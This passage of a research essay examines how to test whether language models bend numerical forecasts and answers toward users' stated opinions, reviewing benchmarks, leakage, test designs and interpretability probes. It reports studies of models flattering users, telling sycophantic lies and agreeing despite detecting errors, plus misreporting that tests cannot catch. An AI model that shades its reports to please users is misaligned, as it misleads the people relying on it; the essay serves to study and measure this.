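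*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' forecasts with real outcomes. In its benchmark, Prophet Arena, models forecast open questions from the betting exchange Kalshi, using prompts that contain recent news and current market prices. In a test on 100 events, the forecasts were on average most accurate when the prompt included both the news and the prices, and least accurate when it included neither.

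GPT-5 had an average squared error of 0.184 on the full set of 1,367 events, compared with 0.187 for the market price. The difference is well within the margin of error. A model that copied the price would also have scored 0.187, so the similar scores don't show how much GPT-5 relied on the price.

The betting results give a slightly better indication. If a model shifts a good estimate partway toward the market price, the result is still on the correct side of the price, so betting on the difference should make money. When Yang and colleagues simulated such bets using GPT-5's forecasts, they returned about 94 cents per dollar. This loss gives no sign that GPT-5 shifted its estimates toward the price, although exchange fees and occasional large payouts on long shots make returns a crude measure.

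Running the calibration regression with the model's probability and the market price as separate predictors of the outcome would be a more direct test. The benchmark already includes all three numbers. Many of its 72,136 yes-or-no markets share an event with others, such as the markets on each team in one championship, so the standard errors should at least be clustered by event.

### Opinions that belong to the user

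In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) used the user's views, but on questions about company filings that already had known answers. For each question, they invented a profile of the user's beliefs, preferences and past behavior that pointed to a wrong answer.

Putting the profile in the prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the FinanceBench questions from 87% to 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 89% to 55%. Neutral context lowered both only to 83%. Direct objections had much less effect on GPT-5.2, which scored 91% after the user rejected its answer and asked it to try again, and 87% after the user proposed a wrong answer. The profile also lowered accuracy less when the models received it through a memory tool, where GPT-5.2 scored 79% and Opus 4.5 scored 73%.

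The filing settles each question, so a contrary opinion deserves almost no weight, and most of the fall in accuracy probably comes from giving it too much. Some of the fall may be reasonable, since a model might fairly answer with a different figure if the profile says that the user prefers a particular definition of profit. Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the models' output acknowledged the profile's influence, and GPT-5.2's did so in only about a quarter of cases.

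None of these studies calculates the S statistic for users' stated views or regresses forecast errors on the gap between a model's report and a user's number. The forecasting studies have outcomes, but they use the opinions of analysts, crowds or markets instead of users, and *The Price of Agreement*, which does include users' opinions, has no forecasts. How much excess weight current models give to users' forecasts is therefore still unknown.

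### When the model already knows the answer

*Leakage* means the model has information about the outcome that the tester didn't intend it to have. For example, it may have learned the outcome in training, or its search tool may have found a crowd's forecast.

A tester can't find the leaked questions just by asking the model what it remembers. Yang and colleagues tried this with 100 Kalshi events that took place before each model's training data ended. GPT-5's reported memories of economic and political events were all correct. Llama 4 Scout's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported memories covered every type of event, but almost all of those about weather and politics were false.

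Leakage doesn't necessarily invalidate an orthogonality test, because an honest model's errors should still be unrelated to the user's view. But it changes what the results mean, and it affects each test differently.

If a model already knows the outcome, comparing its accuracy with that of human forecasters is worthless, since the humans didn't know it. The gap regression can also miss a pull toward the user's view. If a model remembers that turnout was 57%, its error will be close to zero even when the user says 80%. Such questions pull the slope toward zero, so the model may pass the test and still move toward the user's view when it doesn't know the outcome.

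The S statistic can also give a false positive, because a remembered outcome is an exact hit, which doesn't count as overshooting. Suppose a model that isn't influenced by users' views remembers the exact outcome on 20% of the questions. On the rest it overshoots half the time, so S is 0.4. With 200 reports on each side of the users' views, that is four standard errors below 0.5, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model's answers are pulled toward those views. Counting each exact hit as half an overshoot corrects this, and also helps when rounding produces exact hits by chance.

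Leakage also distorts the comparison with a control answer. Suppose a model's typical error on real forecasts is 10 points and the user's is 20, so the right weight for the user's view is 0.2. On old questions, the model's training data contains some information about the outcomes, so its typical error falls to 5 and the right weight falls to 0.06. A model that always gives the user's view a weight of 0.2 will seem to give it 0.14 too much on the old questions, even though 0.2 is right for real forecasts.

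Experiments with randomly drawn views correctly measure the user's influence on the questions asked. But they probably understate the influence on real forecasts, where the model is less confident.

#### Crowd forecasts found by a search tool

If a search returns a good crowd forecast, it is sensible for the model to use it, and the tests treat that forecast as part of the model's belief. But the user's message can change what the model searches for. A user who mentions the betting odds may prompt the model to look up the market price, which it wouldn't have done in the control conversation. The two answers then differ because of both the opinion and the extra information, but the tester would attribute the whole difference to the opinion. Testers can avoid this by supplying the same fixed set of documents in every arm. Yang and colleagues do something similar when they give all their models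 identical news and prices.

#### Hiding names and dates

Some researchers try to prevent recall by removing identifying details from questions. In a task separate from the earnings forecasts, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rank companies by how their shares would perform after a filing. When they replaced company names, tickers and dates with placeholders, the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings fell from 0.076 to 0.072 for same-day returns, and from 0.039 to 0.028 for the next day. So the model's modest success didn't depend mainly on recognizing names. But the remaining financial figures might still identify a company. The check also didn't cover the earnings forecasts, and some of those earnings may have been in the training data, since the filings date from 2001 to 2024.

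The updating study relied partly on telling the model that the date was earlier than it was and that it had no later information. These instructions don't remove anything the model has learned, and Christian and Mazor's finding that models failed to disregard information on request is a reason not to depend on them. Only questions that are still open when the model answers them fully protect against remembered outcomes.

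### A complete test

A tester who wants to measure excess weight should start with numerical questions that an official source will soon settle, such as weekly petrol prices, electricity demand, new unemployment claims or cinema takings. The prompt should specify whether the answer should be a mean or a median. To combine questions with different units, the tester can divide each number by its series' typical weekly change.

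The model answers each question in four arms, with the same documents in each:

| Arm | Added to the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | Shows what the model says without a view |
| High view | A random high number, as the user's forecast | With the low view, measures the user's influence |
| Low view | A random low number, as the user's forecast | With the high view, cancels shocks to the outcome |
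| Real view | A forecast from an actual person | Shows how much weight real views deserve |

The tester draws the high and low numbers separately for each question, at varying distances from the latest published figure but within the range that a real user might suggest. To collect the real views, the tester recruits people to forecast the same quantities before they see any model's answer. The tester could also add arms that use strangers' opinions and openly random numbers, as in the experiments described earlier.

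The recruits should differ in skill, and the tester should analyze skilled and unskilled forecasters separately. Suppose half the recruits deserve a weight of 0.5 and the other half 0.1. A model that gives everyone 0.3 has an average excess weight of zero, even though it overweights the poor forecasters and underweights the good ones.

To reduce noise, the tester runs eight separate conversations per arm and averages the answers. The tester splits the eight control answers into two groups of four, using one to measure how far the model's answer moved and the other to measure how far away the user's number was.

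#### How many questions and how many weeks

Suppose the test has 400 questions, the model's answers vary by about 4 points from one conversation to the next, and the user's high and low stated views are 40 points apart. If the model gives the user's view the same weight on every question, then running eight conversations per arm for each question gives an estimate of that weight with a standard error of about 0.0025.

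The weight that real users' views deserve is much harder to estimate because it depends on outcomes. If the model's typical error is 10 points, the users' is 20, and the errors are independent, the standard error is about 0.02, eight times as large. The tester needs more questions to reduce it, because running more conversations won't help much.

Those questions also have to cover many periods. Suppose the 400 questions are spread over 20 weeks, with 20 in each. Suppose also that, within a week, the errors have a correlation of 0.1 and the distances between users' views and control answers have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error then rises from 0.02 to about 0.028, so an excess weight of 0.1 would still be about three and a half standard errors from zero. If all 400 questions came from two weeks, the standard error would be about 0.066, and the tester could hardly check that figure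 with only two groups.

Weekly questions also make the test shorter, since 20 weekly periods take less than five months. Companies often replace their models within months, so a test with 20 monthly periods could outlast the model it measures. For a longer test, an open model is better because the tester can keep a copy that never changes.

The whole test needs 12,800 conversations for each model, which software can run automatically. Recruiting people who will make 400 careful forecasts, and waiting for the outcomes, will probably take much more effort. The tester should publish the questions, groupings and planned regressions before the first outcome arrives. Someone who has seen the outcomes and can then choose among several tests, user groups and definitions of a period could probably find a pull toward the user's view even in a model that has none.

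## What the tests cannot separate

A tester puts the turnout question to two models. Without a user's view, both answer 60. When the user says 80, both answer 64. Model A's actual estimate is still 60, but it adds 4 points to please the user. Model B's actual estimate is 64, because it overestimates how much users know about turnout. The users are guessing, and turnout on such questions averages 60.

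| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Control answer | 60 | 60 |
| Belief after the user says 80 | 60 | 64 |
| Report | 64 | 64 |
| Average error | −4 | −4 |
| Average error divided by the gap | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Excess weight | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Only the belief differs, and the tester can't observe it.

The same match exists for any amount of bending. Let c be the control answer, u the user's number and w* the weight that number deserves. A model that judges the evidence well but wants to please believes b = c + w*(u − c) and reports (1 − λ)b + λu, which works out as

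r = c + [w* + λ(1 − w*)](u − c)

A second, sincere model gives the user's number the whole weight in square brackets. It believes r and reports r, on every question and for every user. The tests use control answers, stated views, reports and outcomes, which are the same for both models, so any statistic calculated from them is also the same, however many questions the tester asks. If the first model bends more on some questions than on others, the second can overrate users by matching amounts on those questions.

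The two faults need different fixes. To help tell them apart, the tester can add to the prompt that this user's past forecasts were no better than guesses. Model B should return to about 60, while Model A should still shift toward the user's view, since agreeing would please the user as much as before. The result is only a clue, because a model that treats the user's view as evidence may fail to use the new information, and a model that answers to please the user may treat the remark as a request for a frank answer.

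*BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark in which users ask for proofs of false statements, has the same problem. The paper acknowledges that a model attempting such a proof might believe the statement. As a check, it also asked for proofs of the opposite, and Qwen3-4B tried to disprove the original statement in 97.7% of cases. The paper treats this as clear evidence of sycophancy, but a sincere model would also reverse its position if it assumed that people ask for proofs of true statements.

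### Decisions that depend on the belief

Models A and B might act differently if they had to rely on their beliefs. The tester could offer each model a choice between a bet that pays $1 if turnout is below 62 and a bet that pays $1 if it is above. A model that believes turnout will be 60 has reason to choose the first bet, and one that believes it will be 64 has reason to choose the second. The user's view has to stay in the prompt, because without it Model B would believe 60 as well.

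Model A may also side with the user in its bets. Telling it that the user will never see the bet might help, but not if the model learned in training to agree with users regardless of who is reading.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proposes a test that makes no assumption about the model's preferences. If a stated probability is the model's real belief, it should reflect all the model's information relevant to its decision, so adding the decision should not improve a prediction of the outcome. In four medical diagnosis tasks, adding the decision reduced the squared error of the predictions by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, though some of the smaller figures were within the margin of error.

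A tester could apply this to users' views by checking whether a model's bets predict turnout better than its reports do. If Model A bets on its belief while shading its reports, its bets will contain information that its reports lack, unlike Model B's. But a model that panders both when betting and when reporting also passes, and the researchers acknowledge that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent.

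Even bets for real money may not reveal what people believe, because people may care about the outcome itself. Suppose someone gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning but would enjoy a prize twice as much if the candidate won. If accurate forecasts earn a better chance of the prize, this person does best to report a probability of two thirds. Someone who believes the probability is two thirds, and would enjoy the prize equally either way, makes the same choices.

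*Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) shows that one extra choice can reveal the direction of the misreporting. The experimenter needs an action that makes the event more likely, such as a donation to the candidate's campaign. The person then chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both the prize and the donation, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the prize, and tails brings only the donation. Someone who values the prize more if the candidate wins will want the two together, so choosing the first toss shows that the reported probability was too high. Choosing the second shows that it was too low.

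This probably wouldn't expose Model A, which aims for an answer the user will like and is indifferent to how many people vote. It would show no preference between the tosses, so the tester would conclude that it had reported honestly. It is also unclear what could serve as a prize for a language model.

The wording of the bet can also matter. Smolin and Wilder presented identical decisions as bets, as probability thresholds and as costs of different errors. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was presented as a bet, but the strongest models mostly didn't. Offering a bet on each side of 62, instead of one bet to accept or refuse, should reduce this effect.

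### Measurements inside the model

With an open model, researchers can examine the computation as well as the answers. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tested whether twelve open models from five developers fail to detect a user's error or detect it and agree anyway. Attention heads are the components that move information between words, and many of the heads that responded most strongly to false statements also responded most strongly to users' false opinions. When Pandey switched off these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, the model agreed with false opinions 81% of the time instead of 28%, while its accuracy at judging plain statements stayed at about 70%. Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree regardless, which is how Model A behaves.

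However, a model can register a conflict with the user's view without believing that the user is wrong. A patient who defers to a doctor also notices that they disagree. Model B's own estimate is 60, so an internal signal would presumably mark the user's 80 as too high, even though the model's final answer of 64 is sincere.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied the order of events in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ran each exam question with and without a user's false opinion, then copied internal activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the opinion began to have an effect at around layer 12, but the model retrieved an answer only from layer 17 onward. The opinion therefore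 redirected the search for an answer instead of overruling one the model had already found, which looks more like Model B. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a largely different set of attention heads was involved, and several of them seemed to suppress the original answer, which is closer to Model A.

Another approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one kind generally worked well on others, but scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on all the kinds, including sycophantic answers, did well. Ying and colleagues infer that the model represents sycophantic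 lies differently from other falsehoods.

Many of these answers may also not have been lies. Ying and colleagues treated the model's answer without a user as its true belief, then introduced a user with, for example, a PhD in mathematics. A model whose belief changed because of the PhD would count as lying. Any probe for sincerity has this problem, because training it requires examples that someone has already sorted into sincere and insincere.

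### Advisers who want to look accurate

Even if we knew that Model A's belief was 60, the extra 4 points could have a cause other than a wish to please. Economists have shown that advisers may lean toward what the listener already thinks in order to seem competent.

Cheng and Reshidi describe the version by Gentzkow and Shapiro, which applies to questions with two possible answers. Suppose the listener correctly believes that "yes" is 80% likely. An adviser who always knows the truth says "yes" 80% of the time. An adviser who is right only 70% of the time, and reports honestly, says "yes" 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Hearing "yes" therefore raises the listener's opinion of the adviser, and hearing "no" lowers it. A less accurate adviser who knows this has a reason to say "yes" too often.

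Numerical estimates can reverse the incentive. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's work, as Cheng and Reshidi summarize it, forecasters who don't know their own ability stay close to the listener's prior. Forecasters who do know it gain by exaggerating if the listener expects them to report honestly. That expectation matters because exaggerating helps only if the listener takes a bold answer as a sign of good information.

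In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, sycophancy arises because surprising answers are checked more often. The theory predicts that sycophancy disappears both on topics where the model is almost as reliable as advertised and on topics where it knows almost nothing. Sincere over-deference should instead increase as the model knows less. If a model thinks users' typical errors are half their true size, and its own errors are independent of theirs, the apparent λ rises from close to zero where the model is well informed toward 0.75 where it knows very little. A tester could estimate λ separately for topics on which the model's control answers are more and less accurate. If λ fell on the topics the model knows least about, that would count against this kind of sincere mistake, but many other differences between topics could also cause the fall.

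Hörner and Onuchic's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) studies a judge with a rough idea of the truth who must choose between an expert and an uninformed "quack", much as human raters choose between two chatbots' answers during training. In the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert is truthful. In the simplest version, the quack doesn't pander either, because the judge favors the more extreme answer when both are plausible. When some truths are more likely than others, or the judge's information is less simple in form, the quack may shift toward moderate answers that the judge will find plausible. The theory thus attributes pandering to models that lack information about the question, but that is also when a sincere model has the most reason to rely on users.

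### Fear of one kind of error

Some forecasters have good reason to be wrong on average. An election office that orders ballot papers would much rather have too many than too few. If a shortage is three times as bad as a surplus of the same size, and turnout follows a bell curve around 60 with a standard deviation of 10, the best number to plan for is 66.7, because turnout has a 75% chance of falling below it. The average error is −6.7, even though the office's belief about turnout is correct.

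Lee and Wang (2025), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, build on a method by Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann for such cases. In its simplest form, the penalty for a forecast error e is

α|e| if the outcome is above the report, and (1 − α)|e| if it is below

The method also covers penalties based on squared errors. The tester doesn't know α, so they first estimate it from the forecaster's errors, then test whether a single α explains them all. For the election office, α is 0.75, so turnout should fall below the report 75% of the time whatever the user thinks. If it did so 85% of the time when the user's number was high and 65% when it was low, fear of shortages alone couldn't explain the pattern.

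An ordinary regression with an intercept also corrects for this bias if it is the same on every question. But the bias grows with uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 20, the office would plan for 73.5. If users tend to state higher numbers on less predictable questions, reports will exceed outcomes by the most where users' numbers are highest, and the tester will see a pull that doesn't exist.

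Lee and Wang warn that the result depends heavily on which variables the tester includes. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, their estimates of α were close to 0.5 for output and prices but not for consumption and investment. A value near 0.5 implies that forecasters disliked both kinds of error equally.

With a language model, the tester can state the penalty in the prompt and draw the user's views at random, which removes any link between those views and uncertainty. Neither step helps if the kind of error the model treats as worse depends on the user's view. A model that treats guessing too low as worse when the user's number is high, and guessing too high as worse when it is low, will shift toward the user every time. Its answers are rational under those penalties, but this is just another way of describing a pull toward the user's view.

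### Means, medians and modes

Suppose a film will most likely earn $10 million, but a small chance of a hit raises the mean to $20 million. If the prompt asks only for "a forecast", the model may answer $10 million, and its errors (outcome minus forecast) will average +$10 million. A user thinking of the mean may say $20 million. For films with a higher chance of a hit, both the user's number and the model's average error will be higher, so the model will seem to have given the user's view too little weight, which can hide a real pull toward that view.

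The method that Dimitriadis and colleagues applied to the New York Fed's earnings survey tests forecasts as means, medians, modes and mixtures of them. Forecasts of US output by the Federal Reserve's staff passed as means but failed as medians and modes. Answers from younger people with below-median incomes failed on every measure. The method can't identify which measure a forecaster intended when the distribution is symmetric, but the mean, median and mode usually coincide in that case, so the choice doesn't matter.

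Even if the prompt asks for a specific measure, such as the mean, the model may get it wrong. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite an early experiment in which people predicted medians and modes accurately but struggled with means. A tester can check the model's stated mean by also asking for the probabilities of several ranges and calculating the mean from those.

### Answers that change the outcome

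A central bank reads an inflation forecast and then sets interest rates, which change inflation. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, prove that in this situation the forecast with the smallest expected squared error can be biased if the forecaster is unsure how strongly the bank will react.

A simplified example shows why. Inflation will be 4 points above target if the bank does nothing. For each point above target in the forecast, the bank's response will remove either 0 or 2 points, with equal chances. If the forecast is 2, inflation will be 4 or 0 points above target, so the forecast is right on average and its average squared error is 4. If the forecast is 1.6, inflation will be 4 or 0.8 points above target, so the forecast is 0.8 too low on average, but its average squared error is 3.2. The error is smaller because the bank reacts less to a lower forecast,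 which makes the outcome less variable.

Errors like these are predictable, so an orthogonality test would reject even an honest forecaster. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu point to the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts, for which the slope of outcomes on forecasts was around 1 in the late 1980s, turned negative in the 2000s and was later indistinguishable from zero. They don't claim that feedback is the only explanation.

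When a forecast affects the outcome, it can also hide a pull toward the user's view. Suppose a user expects 80 people at an event. The model believes 60 but says 64, the user advertises a little more, and 64 people come. The error is zero even though the model moved its answer toward the user's. In an experiment, the tester can easily avoid this by choosing outcomes that users can't affect or by keeping the answers secret until the outcome is known. Neither remedy is available for records of ordinary conversations about users' own plans.

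### Evidence that the model misreads

A model that overreacts to the latest news can appear to be pulled toward users' views if users follow the same news. Comparing its answer with the control answer reveals this misreading because both contain the same overreaction. Drawing the views at random avoids the problem because they are then unrelated to the news.

A harder case is when the user's view changes how the model reads the evidence. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's initial leaning. If a user says 80 and the model lists mostly reasons for high turnout, its forecast will be too close to 80 even if it forecasts honestly from that list. The control answer correctly shows that the user caused the shift, but flattery, overrating the user and a one-sided search for reasons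 would all produce the same shift. Giving the model the same documents in every conversation doesn't prevent it from focusing on different passages.

### Pulls that cancel out

Suppose λ is 0.2 on political questions and −0.2 on economic ones, with equal numbers of each. The regression on random numbers then gives a slope of zero, S is 0.50, and the regression on the gap gives a slope of about −0.04. The tests detect almost no distortion, although the model distorts every answer.

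The pull toward the user's view plausibly varies between topics. Cheng and Reshidi cite a study in which models adopted wrong answers from self-described experts more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot gave significantly more arguments for the user's leaning in 23 of 30 tasks, but significantly more against it in one.

Analyzing each topic separately can reveal distortions that cancel across topics, but dividing 400 questions equally among four topics doubles the standard errors. With 20 topics, about one will seem to show a pull or a push by chance, so the tester should choose the topics before seeing the results. Opposite distortions within a topic can still cancel.

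Asking each question with both a high and a low view avoids the need to choose topics, because each pair of reports gives the model's weight on that question alone. With views 40 points apart, eight conversations for each view, and answers that vary by about 4 points, the standard error for a single question is about 0.05, so the tester could easily distinguish a weight of 0.2 from one of −0.2. But this gives only the weight the model gave the view. The weight the view deserved is still an average over many questions, because each question has only one outcome, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in that average.

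### Questions of value

No outcome will show whether eating meat is wrong or whether a user should value family above a career, so these questions have no forecast error and no measure of how much weight the user's view deserved. A tester can still measure how far the view moved the answer and check whether the model's answers are coherent. But on a question about the user's own life, the user's values may deserve nearly all the weight, so a large shift doesn't show that anything went wrong.

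Results from factual questions may not carry over to questions of opinion. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to detect when a model gave in to a user on a factual matter, then tried them on conversations where it gave in on a matter of opinion. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the probes scored 0.91 in Gemma 3 12B but only 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B. A tester could replace a value question with a factual one, such as how many people in a survey will call eating meat wrong. The answer can be checked against the survey, but a model might answer honestly and still echo the user's moral opinions.

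### What bent advice does to users

A chatbot can favor the user's view without making users more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to make decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing, predicting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot before deciding, and others decided without one. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, but the choices of people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together among those who talked to it than among those who didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to widen.

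The turnout example shows how this can happen. One user says 80 and the model answers 64, while another says 40 and the model answers 56. Both answers are pulled toward the user's number. If each user then moves halfway to the answer, they end up at 72 and 48, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24.

Users may also correct for the pull toward their view. A user who says 80 and knows that the model moves a fifth of the way toward the user's view can work back from the model's answer of 64 to 60. If that user made the same correction to an answer of 60 from a model that wasn't pulled, the result would be 55.

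Choices converged less when Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, but they ended up no further apart than without a chat. Participants who used AI less than once a week also converged less, perhaps because they were less used to discounting its agreement.
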